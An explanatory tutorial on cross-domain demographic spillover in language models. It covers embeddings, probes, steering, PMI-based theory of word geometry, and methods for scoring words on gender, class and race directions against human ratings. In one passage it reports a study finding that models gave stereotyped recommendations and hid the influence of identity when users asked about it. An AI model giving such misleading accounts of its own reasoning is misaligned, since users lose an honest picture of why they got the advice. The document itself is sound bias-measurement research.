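# How language models carry demographic associations into unrelated domains, and how to measure it

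## What cross-domain spillover is and what a measurement must show

Language models learn to predict the next word in large collections of text, and in doing so they learn which jobs, sports, foods and names go with which social groups. Cross-domain spillover occurs when a cue from one domain carries a demographic association that changes a model's representation or answer in another domain. A cue is the piece of context whose effect a researcher tests, such as a name, a hobby or a shop mentioned in passing.

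Suppose a chatbot has stored the fact that a user likes boxing, and the user asks whether to become a carpenter or a hairdresser. If the chatbot tends to answer "carpenter", but tends to answer "hairdresser" to an otherwise identical user who likes dance, then the hobby has changed its career advice. The most likely link is gender, since most text associates boxing and carpentry with men, and dance and hairdressing with women. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-5. It recommended male-typed jobs in 82.7% of cases when the stored sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women.

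Such a gap can come about in more than one way, and telling the possibilities apart takes some vocabulary.

### The basic concepts

An **embedding** is the list of numbers (a vector) that a model uses to represent a word or a piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined an embedding learned from Google News text, in which each word had 300 numbers.

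**Cosine similarity** measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a **direction**. The vector for "she" minus the vector for "he" points roughly from male to female. This is a demographic direction, meaning one along which words differ by gender, race, class or another group attribute. A word's **projection** is how far its vector extends along a direction. If the gender direction is (1, 0) and a word's vector is (0.6, 0.8), its projection is 0.6. When Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the she–he direction, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end,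 and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end.

Chatbots run on a **transformer**, a network that passes text through a stack of layers. Each word enters as a vector called an embedding, and every layer adds to that vector, partly by drawing on the other words in the text. The vectors at each layer are the model's **activations**. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its activations differ after "river" and after "loan". Activations can therefore hold the information that a particular user boxes, whereas the embedding of "boxing" can hold only the word's general meaning. In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with public weights, each activation has 2,880 numbers and the stack has 24 layers.

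A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from a model's activations. A researcher might train one on activations from conversations in which users state their gender, then apply it to a conversation that mentions only a sport. **Steering** means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs, to see how the output changes. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, illustrate steering with the word "piano". Pushing its activations towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call a piano soft.

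All these tools assume that a concept such as gender corresponds to a straight line in the space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Learned stereotypes and their extensions

Some associations come fairly directly from the training text. Writers often refer to nurses as "she", so the model learns a vector for "nurse" that lies nearer to "she" than to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "direct bias" for an association between a gender-neutral word and a pair of gendered words.

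Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "indirect bias" for associations between two gender-neutral words that arise from gender. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". This can happen without any text about receptionists who play softball, because both words are associated with women. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they removed the gender component from both vectors and measured how much of the similarity disappeared. The result was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", as expected, since pitcher is a position in softball.

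Cross-domain spillover extends this idea from word vectors to the activations and answers of a working model. In both cases, two words can lean toward the same gender but be similar for other reasons. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, for example, but their similarity doesn't depend on gender. For most pairs, gender accounts for part of the similarity, such as 29% for "registered nurse" and "softball" and 20% for "bookkeeper" and "softball". A good measure therefore gives the share of a link that is due to the group attribute, rather than only showing that two words are close and lean the same way.

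### What "unrelated" means

In some tests, the cue gives no information about the answer. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) told models that Henry likes koalas, then asked for Michael's favourite food. This tested for semantic leakage, the tendency of generated text to be related in meaning to a prompt word that should be irrelevant. They also described an unnamed person walking past a cosmetics store and asked for the person's gender. In such tests, the correct effect is zero, or so close to zero that any consistent shift in the answers counts as an error.

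The boundary is easy to cross, however. In another version of the test, the person *shops* at the cosmetics store. Chen, West and Gonen treat this as equally uninformative, which is harder to accept, because cosmetics stores presumably have more female customers than male. A model that leans towards "female" may be using a real regularity, and the dispute is then about whether, and how much, it should use it.

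A hypothetical example shows how weak such a regularity can be. Suppose women make up 80% of people who dance and 20% of people who box, and 5% of women and 1% of men hold a certain job. If the hobby is otherwise unrelated to the job, 4.2% of dancers and 1.8% of boxers hold it. The gap of 4 percentage points between women and men shrinks to 2.4 between dancers and boxers. A model that recommended the job to most dancers and few boxers would be right about the direction of the difference but would greatly overstate its size.

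Models overstate such links. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographics. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but it explained up to about 67% in the simulated answers.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, borrow a formula from psychology for how a real difference becomes an exaggerated one:

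predicted average of group A = (1 + γ) × (true average of A) − γ × (true average of B)

The formula applies where A has the higher true average. The prediction is accurate when γ is zero, and a positive γ moves the prediction for group A away from group B in proportion to the true gap between them. If the two groups average 5 and 3 on a seven-point scale and γ is 0.5, the prediction for group A is 6. Psychologists call this the "kernel of truth" account of stereotypes, though Jeoung and colleagues add that some stereotypes contain no truth. In their tests, models often exaggerated the positions of the US political parties more than human respondents did.

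A model that weights the link correctly may still be wrong to use it. A user who asks which career would suit them has not asked which jobs are common among people with similar hobbies, but users often want recommendations that take account of who they are. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that models gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users revealed their identity on purpose or through incidental cues, and that the models' answers obscured this influence when users asked about it. They argue that chatbots should disclose when identity has shaped a recommendation. Researchers therefore have to state their standard in advance, because the same shift in output can be an error under one standard and an acceptable inference under another.

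### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Studies of spillover often conflate three claims: that an association is present in the model's representation, that it appears in the outputs, and that it appears in the outputs because it is present in the representation.

The representation claim needs an internal measurement, such as a projection or a probe score, that agrees with an external one, such as employment statistics or human ratings. It also needs a baseline, since a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. One common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Barez and colleagues stress that even a large difference shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations, not that later layers of the model use it.

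The output claim can be tested without access to the model's internals. The test needs matched prompts that differ only in the cue, a control prompt without the cue, and enough repetitions to distinguish a shift from chance. It must also measure the output that the claim is about. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the prompt required a guess about schooling, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 for high status than it gave common surnames. When the same model scored otherwise identical applications, the surname changed the score by 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated only weakly with its effect on decisions (r = 0.20), although eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

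Abdullah X's two measurements are both of outputs, so they don't show how internal geometry relates to behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed. According to the literature review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), early work on word embeddings found that reducing bias in the vectors brought little reliable benefit in later tasks, and studies of newer models have reported both weak and strong links.

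Testing the causal claim requires an intervention in which the researcher changes the representation, leaves the prompt alone, and checks whether the output moves as predicted. Kozlowski and Boutyline did this with 32 scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Steering a word along one scale changed the model's ratings of it on the others, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. This is good evidence that overlapping directions produce spillover when an experimenter steers the model. To test whether a cue such as boxing has its effect through gender, the researcher must also keep "boxing" in the prompt, remove the gender component from the activations, and check whether the shift in career advice shrinks. Steering is also imprecise, because a single added vector can alter several features at once.

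The causal claim does not follow from the other two. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows why, using transformers that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but swapping in vectors from another picture left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count there. A demographic probe could likewise detect an association that doesn't affect the model's output, or miss one that does.

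### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation to spillover is direct co-occurrence. If the training text often mentions boxers who work as carpenters, the model may have learned to link the sport with the job without gender playing any part. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched a sample of the public training text of one model, OLMo, and found that the share of women among people practising a sport or job correlated with the gender that the model inferred from it (about 0.78 and 0.80). This supports the explanation that the model links sports and jobs through gender. However, they did not count how often particular sports and jobs appear together, so direct co-occurrence remains possible.

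Counting would help, but raw counts can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers tend not to state the expected gender. Judging by those counts alone, nursing would look like a male profession. Stronger evidence would be an effect that persists for pairs of sports and jobs that rarely appear together in the text, and that weakens when the gender component is removed.

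Shared vocabulary is a subtler problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds by recognising individual words that happen to be nouns or verbs. Similarly, a gender probe that has learned from sentences like "I'm a woman" may detect the word "woman" and little else. Testing it on sentences that contain no gendered words guards against this. Overlap between cue and answer also needs checking. If a user likes dance and the model suggests "dance teacher", the repeated word is enough to explain the answer.

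Finally, small changes of wording shift a model's output regardless of what the words mean. Chen, West and Gonen measured this effect with 21 gender-neutral concepts, such as swimming and a coffee shop. Adding one of these to the scene multiplied the odds of "she" over "he" by between 1.1 and 1.3, depending on the model. Stereotyped concepts in the same position multiplied the odds of the expected gender by about 1.9 on average. Part of any single shift therefore comes from phrasing. That part consistently pushed towards "she", so it cancels in an average over both male-leaning and female-leaning concepts. The test also used four paraphrases of each sentence so that the result would not depend on one phrasing.

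Abdullah X's surname test needed similar precautions. Elite surnames tend to be rare, so the test included rare surnames with no particular status, and all eight models still gave the elite ones more points for high status. The test also compared applications with and without names. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with elite surnames 2.7 points lower than nameless ones, but it also scored those with common surnames 3.3 points lower and those with rare surnames 5.8 points lower. The presence of any name, rather than elite status, most likely lowered the scores.

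## Why vector geometry links domains that never appear together

Words such as "softball" and "receptionist" can have similar vectors even if they never appear together, because a model has far too few numbers per word to record every pair separately. Training instead gives each word a few hundred scores on shared patterns such as gender, and words from distant domains can score similarly on the same pattern. Researchers understand this process best for static word vectors, which stay the same in every sentence.

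### From counts to vectors

Imagine a window of ten words that slides along a text. Let P(i) be the share of all words that are word i, and let P(i,j) be the share of word pairs within the window that consist of i and j. If the two words were unrelated, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). The ratio

M(i,j) = P(i,j) / P(i)P(j)

therefore measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would produce. Suppose "she" is 1 in every 200 words and "nurse" is 1 in every 10,000. Chance would make them 1 in every 2 million pairs. If they are in fact 3 in every 2 million, M is 3. If "boxer" is as common as "nurse" but appears near "she" half as often as chance predicts, M is 0.5.

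The logarithm of M is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive for "she" and "nurse" (1.10), negative for "she" and "boxer" (−0.69), and zero for unrelated words.

A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a table of 100 million PMI values. Any symmetric table like this is a sum of layers. Each layer has one score per word and one overall weight, and its entry for words i and j is the weight times the score of i times the score of j. The list of scores is an eigenvector of the table, and the weight is its eigenvalue. All the layers together reproduce the table exactly, and the few with the largest weights give a good approximation. A word's vector consists of its scores on those leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue:

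W(i) = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …)

Using 300 eigenvectors reduces 100 million numbers to 3 million. The dot product of two words' vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, approximates the words' PMI.

Word2vec, the program that made word vectors popular in 2013, adjusts its vectors a little at a time as it reads text, without ever building this table. Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that its dot products would match the PMI table if the vectors had enough dimensions, but in practice they always have too few. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this realistic case for a close approximation of word2vec. Training converges to the leading eigenvectors of a slightly different table, whose entries are 2(M − 1)/(M + 1). That gives 1 for "she" and "nurse"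 and −0.67 for "she" and "boxer", close to the logarithms in the PMI table. When trained on Wikipedia, the model learned the eigenvectors one at a time, starting with those with the largest eigenvalues, and each of the leading ones matched a recognisable topic.

The two tables differ most for words that never appear together. For these pairs, M is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, while the entry in the second table is only −2. Many pairs of uncommon words have a count of zero only because the text is finite. A method that fitted the logarithm directly would use most of its capacity to reproduce those zeros.

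### Why the same difference repeats

In vectors of this kind, king − man + woman is close to queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which each word is defined by two-valued attributes, such as masculine or feminine and royal or common. Each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words appear together. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

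Take invented strengths of 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty. "King" and "prince" agree on both attributes, so M is 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. "King" and "woman" differ on both, so M is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. If each word has the value +1 or −1 on an attribute, the term is a constant plus γ times the product of the two words' values, where

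γ = ½ ln[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]

This is the layered form described above, with the attribute values as the scores. The eigenvectors of the PMI table are then the attributes themselves, apart from one constant that is the same for every word. Each word's coordinate on an attribute is either +√γ or −√γ, which comes to 0.74 for gender and 1.05 for royalty:

| Word | Gender (masculine positive) | Royalty |
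|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| man | 0.74 | −1.05 |
| woman | −0.74 | −1.05 |
| queen | −0.74 | 1.05 |

King − man is (0, 2.10), and so is queen − woman. The differences are parallel because changing a word's royalty moves it by the same amount whatever its gender. The same holds for any other attribute, so all domains in this model share one gender axis, and a feminine sport and a feminine job have the same gender coordinate as "queen".

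*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) discusses an older explanation, under which an analogy holds when swapping "king" for "queen" changes each nearby word's probability by the same ratio as swapping "man" for "woman". The attribute model meets this condition exactly, because the royalty factor cancels.

Real words only roughly meet this condition, so Korchinski and colleagues tested whether the result holds with noisy, incomplete data. With 12 attributes, they added noise and kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed over 97% of the table. The analogies still worked almost perfectly. Using the logarithm of M mattered more. A table of raw M values has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as "royal and feminine", and these disrupt the parallel differences. On Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithm also gave more correct analogies than vectors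 built from M.

### Deleting the direct evidence

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether links like the one between "king" and "queen" depend on sentences that mention both words. For each relation, such as male–female or country–capital, they deleted every sentence that contained one of the test's word pairs and retrained word2vec from scratch. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, so that "king" could not appear with "woman" either.

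The table gives the percentage of analogies that the vectors completed correctly.

| Relation and training text | Full text | Pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family words, web pages | 91.1 | 85.0 | 69.8 |
| Family words, Wikipedia | 78.1 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Male–female, web pages | 48.0 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| Male–female, Wikipedia | 51.8 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| World capitals, web pages | 49.4 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

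The gender relations kept most of their accuracy after deletion. Analogy scores are a flawed measure of what vectors contain, but comparing them before and after deletion is fair. Deletion also makes the affected words rarer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Chiang and colleagues checked this by adding sentences that contained each word without its partner, and the results barely changed. Accuracy fell more for world capitals, though many of the errors were near misses. For the capital of Spain, the retrained vectors ranked Barcelona and Valencia highest and Madrid fifth.

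The attribute model explains why so much survives the deletions. With 8 attributes there are 256 possible words, so the row for "king" has 256 entries. Deleting the pair "king" and "queen" changes one entry. The other 255 still reflect that "king" is masculine, because it appears more often than chance with other masculine words and less often with feminine ones. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the deletions grows no faster than the square root of that number, so in a large vocabulary the deletions hardly affect the vectors.

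Cross-domain spillover involves a bigger gap, since a whole set of sports may never appear with a whole set of jobs. The closest test of this is in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers erased every entry linking one month to another from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words. Word vectors of 1,000 numbers each, built from the remaining entries, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values.

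The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so such words can show each month's place in the year even if no sentence names two months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Compression was also necessary, because vectors as long as the vocabulary would have reproduced the table exactly, including its gaps.

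Gendered words such as "she", "her" and women's names could link sports to jobs in the same way. The calendar experiment makes this plausible, but the gender associations of sports and jobs are weaker and less regular than the pattern of the seasons.

### A worked example with three axes

This example uses four vectors of length 1 in a space with one axis each for gender, sport and job. Positive values on the gender axis are feminine.

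| Word | Gender | Sport | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| softball | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| boxing | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| carpenter | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product. For "softball" and "nurse" it is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

The cosine between "boxing" and "nurse" is −0.36. The sport and job axes are at right angles, so the similarity comes entirely from gender. Setting the gender coordinates to zero would make the cosines of "nurse" with "softball" and "boxing" both zero. "Softball" is closer to "nurse" than to "boxing" (0.28), although softball and boxing are both sports.

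If these dot products were PMI values, the vectors would imply that "softball" and "nurse" appear together about 1.4 times as often as expected by chance (e^0.36), and "boxing" and "nurse" about 0.7 times as often. The vectors imply this even if the text contains neither pair.

Gender contributes the product of the two vectors' gender coordinates to their cosine, so its contribution shrinks faster than the coordinates do. Real vectors also encode hundreds of other properties, which leaves less room for gender. If both gender coordinates fell from 0.6 to 0.2, gender's contribution would fall from 0.36 to 0.04. Other attributes add their own products, so if a sport and a job both lean masculine but differ in social class, the two contributions could cancel out.

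The example also shows what happens when something moves a vector. Let f and g be directions of length 1, and move a vector w a distance c along f. Its projection on g changes from w·g to (w + cf)·g, which is a change of

c × (f·g) = c·cos(f, g)

Moving a vector by 0.5 along the "softball" direction raises its projection on "nurse" by 0.18, and moving it by 0.5 along "boxing" lowers that projection by 0.18. Moving it along the pure sport axis would not change the projection. The change therefore comes from the gender component that a cue such as "softball" has in addition to its sport component.

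The effect is larger for a choice between two jobs. Nurse − carpenter is (1.2, 0, 0), which lies entirely along the gender axis because the job coordinates cancel. The cosine between "softball" and this difference is 0.6, so the same move of 0.5 shifts the comparison by 0.3. Real jobs differ in pay, training and much else, which weakens the effect. A question that offers one male-typed and one female-typed job is still an especially sensitive test for gender spillover, and its result will overstate the effect on most career questions.

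The rule is exact for the vectors themselves. A transformer's answers need not change in proportion, because it rescales its vectors between layers and passes them through nonlinear steps. However, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports roughly proportional side effects.

### Crowding or meaning

The rule applies whatever makes two directions overlap. Researchers have offered two explanations, and one is lack of space. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this problem in small networks trained on artificial data. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. This was possible because the features were sparse, meaning that few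 were active at once. Superposition causes interference, in which one active feature slightly activates others. A network can filter out much of this interference with a nonlinear step that sets small or negative values to zero.

Crowding alone would produce overlaps that have little to do with meaning. "Softball" would be as likely to overlap with "plumber" as with "nurse", and models trained separately would show different overlaps. The overlaps would also be small, because spaces with many dimensions have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 300 dimensions and 0.02 for 2,880.

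The other explanation is that directions overlap because their meanings are related. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes networks that store each item as a pattern of activity across many units. When such a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections of every unit in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to link gorillas with onions. Perpendicular patterns would prevent this, but the network could then no longer generalise. Hinton and colleagues point out that people call the effect generalisation when it helps and interference when the items are unrelated. On this view, spillover from softball to nursing comes from the same process that lets a model apply what it has learned to new cases.

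Their example also suggests how a link can weaken. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections build up in the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes attached mainly to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. Enough text about male nurses and women who box could narrow an association in a similar way.

The two explanations are compatible. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes "incidental" interference from "structural" interference, in which features share a space because their relationships matter. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of interference in a network trained to compress and then rebuild a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. "Beatles" was too rare to get a direction largely to itself, and the network could hardly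 rebuild it when it was the only word present. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The nonlinear step suppressed false positives in passages that contained similar words but not "Beatles".

Related words clustered most strongly when the network had few dimensions. The clusters weakened with more dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as is common for language models. The penalty encourages words to share directions because sharing needs smaller weights than giving each word its own. Prieto and colleagues also note that the overlaps help less when a passage departs from the usual correlations. A passage about a user who boxes and wants to become a nurse is one example.

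Evidence from large language models suggests that at least the larger overlaps come from meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues examined embeddings from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These embeddings have over a thousand dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for perpendicular directions, but scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard still overlapped. The patterns of overlap resembled those in human ratings and were similar across the three model families. When they applied a transformation that removes much of this overlap, the embeddings' correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%.

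The size of a single overlap can't distinguish a weak association from chance. A gender contribution of 0.04, for example, is no larger than the chance overlap between two 300-number vectors. Averaging over many sports and jobs helps because chance overlaps vary in sign and tend to cancel out, while a shared gender component does not. Real word vectors are also concentrated in part of their space, so researchers need to measure the chance level for each model instead of relying on the formula.

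### From word vectors to transformers

For word vectors, the mathematics and the deletion experiments support each other, but the proofs rest on simplifications. Korchinski and colleagues treat attributes as binary and independent, whereas "nurse" is only somewhat feminine, and gender and occupation are related in real text. Their model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank".

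There are reasons to expect similar geometry in transformers, even though they learn a different task, next-word prediction, and their activations depend on context. *Symmetry in language statistics* cites evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that next-word prediction also produces concepts as the leading components of the training statistics. In the calendar study, Karkada and colleagues used word-pair statistics alone to derive the shapes that months and historical years should form, and found close matches inside a large language model. Those results concern time and place, so extending them to gender, race or class is an extrapolation.

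Chiang and colleagues needed about 83 days of computing to train 184 sets of word vectors. Repeating their experiment on a large language model would take far more computing, because the model would have to be retrained on filtered text. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used a small artificial task instead. They invented a set of items arranged in chains that spread out from a central item, and trained transformers only on pairs of neighbours. The transformers gave similar vectors to the two ends of each chain, although the two had never appeared in the same training example. If the transformers had memorised the pairs as a lookup table, items further apart on a chain would have had unrelated vectors.

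Lack of space does not explain this result, because the same small networks learned the pairs as a lookup table when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze their vectors. With trainable vectors, the lookup table was also much quicker to find, taking about 2 training steps in one test compared with about 100 for the geometric arrangement. In a simpler network, they found that the geometry arises because training tends to favour the leading eigenvectors, but they leave its cause in transformers open. The result shows that a transformer can link items it has never seen together, but the chains are much tidier than language, so it gives no estimate of how strongly a real model links sports to jobs.

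The theory's largest gap is that it doesn't explain how context changes a word's associations. Karkada and colleagues give the example of "May", which can be a month or a verb. When the prompt made clear that it meant the month, the months formed a better circle from layer to layer. A transformer could similarly weaken the masculine association of "boxing" after a user writes "I'm a woman who boxes". Word-pair statistics can predict the association that "boxing" starts with, but not how much of it remains after the model has processed the rest of the conversation.

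## Building a demographic direction and scoring unrelated words on it

Researchers can measure a word's initial demographic association from its vector alone. They build a demographic direction from words that differ mainly in gender, class or race, then see where words from other domains, such as sports and foods, fall along it.

### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of words whose meanings differ mainly in the attribute, such as "woman" and "man" for gender or "rich" and "poor" for class.
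2. Within each pair, subtract one vector from the other, always in the same order.
3. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1.
4. Scale the vector of each word of interest to length 1 and project it onto the direction. The projection then equals the cosine similarity between the word and the direction.
5. Compare the scores with people's ratings of the same words.

Averaging matters because the words in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation or refer to people in general. Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, woman − man is (0.9, 0.3), she − he is (0.7, −0.3), and the vector for "softball" is (0.6, 0.8). With both differences scaled to length 1, "softball" scores 0.82 on the first and 0.24 on the second. Averaging the original differences cancels their second components, which here represent the unrelated differences,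 and gives (0.8, 0). Scaled to length 1, the average is (1, 0), and "softball" scores 0.6 on it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the vector differences for ten gender pairs were far from parallel. Instead of averaging them, they took the first principal component, the line along which the ten differences vary most. It accounted for most of the variation, which would not happen with ten random vectors. They also tested each pair separately on 100 words that crowd workers considered stereotypically male or female, such as "football" and "sewing", by checking whether each word lay closer to the member of the pair that matched its stereotype. Accuracy ranged from 75% for "female" and "male" to 91% for "daughter" and "son".

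A score of zero may not be neutral. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the cause. Comparing words with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with zero.

### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, applied this procedure to 59 everyday words from seven domains (sports, music, food, vehicles, clothing, occupations and first names). They also asked 398 people in the US to rate each word from 0 to 100 on three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and white to African American. For example, respondents rated how working class or upper class a steak is.

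The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were younger than the US population (34 years old on average, compared with 47), and a smaller share were African American (7%, compared with 13%). Kozlowski and colleagues weighted the answers by sex, education and race to partly correct for these differences.

The directions came from 10 gender pairs, 42 class pairs and 7 race pairs (such as "African" and "European"). The table gives the correlation between the words' scores and their average ratings for three sets of vectors. GloVe is a program that learns word vectors from counts of how often words appear together.

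| Training text | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News articles (word2vec) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (GloVe) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Books from 2000 to 2012 (word2vec) | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that the scores account for. In the Google News vectors, this share is 77% for gender and 34% for class, but for race in the books it is only 7%. With so few words, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.38 to 0.73, so the three results for class are indistinguishable. Kozlowski and colleagues also picked words that would differ widely on the scales, so words picked at random would probably give lower correlations.

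They then looked at each domain separately, using the Google News vectors. For each pair of words whose ratings differed significantly, they checked whether the scores ranked them in the same order as the ratings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Domain | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 87.9% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| Food | 88.2% | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| Music | 72.2% | 88.9% | 100% |
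| Occupations | 93.6% | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| Vehicles | 82.4% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Clothing | 74.4% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| First names | 95.2% | 77.3% | 94.7% |
| All domains | 84.8% | 75.3% | 69.1% |

The race direction ordered music genres perfectly but did little better than chance on occupations and clothing. For clothing, at least, there was little difference to recover, since the standard deviation of respondents' race ratings was only 4.7 points, compared with 32.5 for first names. The class direction did worst on occupations, which is a problem for studies of career advice.

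For class, the figure for all domains combined is lower than the figure for each individual domain except occupations. The combined figure appears to include pairs from different domains, such as "golf" and "lawyer". If so, scores are less comparable across domains than within them. A researcher testing whether "softball" is feminine should therefore compare it with other sports before comparing it with jobs.

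The method also works on older text and on other scales. In 1958, the psychologists Jenkins, Russell and Suci published 30 college students' ratings of 360 common words on 20 scales, such as kind–cruel and rounded–angular. Kozlowski and colleagues scored 349 of these words with vectors trained on books from the 1950s. The scores correlated significantly with the ratings on all 20 scales, and the correlation was above 0.60 on six. Correlations were generally lower on scales where the students had rated most words near the middle.

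When the vectors agree with survey ratings, this shows that they reflect common perceptions, which can be wrong. An earlier version of *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) gives the example of techno. African American artists in Detroit helped create it in the 1980s, but both the survey respondents and the vectors placed it towards the white end of the scale.

Gender can be a small part of what the vectors encode even when agreement is close. In the 2018 version, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the gender direction accounted for 0.57% of the variation among all words in the Google News vectors. A random direction in 300 dimensions would account for about 0.33% on average, and the best possible single direction accounted for 3.65%.

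### Choosing the pairs

A direction built from a single word pair captures class poorly. In the vectors trained on recent books, directions built from one of the 42 class pairs had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the class ratings. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added pairs, but 10 pairs did nearly as well as 40.

How the words are paired matters much less. Matching the 42 "rich" words with the 42 "poor" words at random made the results only slightly worse. This is because the average of the differences equals the average of the "rich" vectors minus the average of the "poor" vectors, however the words are matched. Pairing can make a difference only if the researcher scales each difference to length 1 before averaging.

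A comparison of the study's two versions suggests that the choice of words on the list matters more. Both versions used the same 10 gender pairs, and the gender correlations for the Google News and web vectors did not change. For class, the 2018 version used 8 pairs and the 2019 version used 42, and the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for Google News and from 0.40 to 0.57 for the web vectors. Researchers who try several lists and report only the best one will therefore overstate how well the method works. They can avoid this by fixing the list in advance or reporting the results for every list they try.

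Words with a second meaning cause a different problem. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so a direction built from them partly measures colour. Capital letters help separate the two meanings, but Kozlowski and colleagues had converted the books' text to lower case, which merged "Black" with "black" and reduced the race pairs from seven to five. They give the lower-casing as one possible reason for the low correlation of 0.27, along with the large share of technical and scientific writing in the books. As a result, they left race out of their historical analysis.

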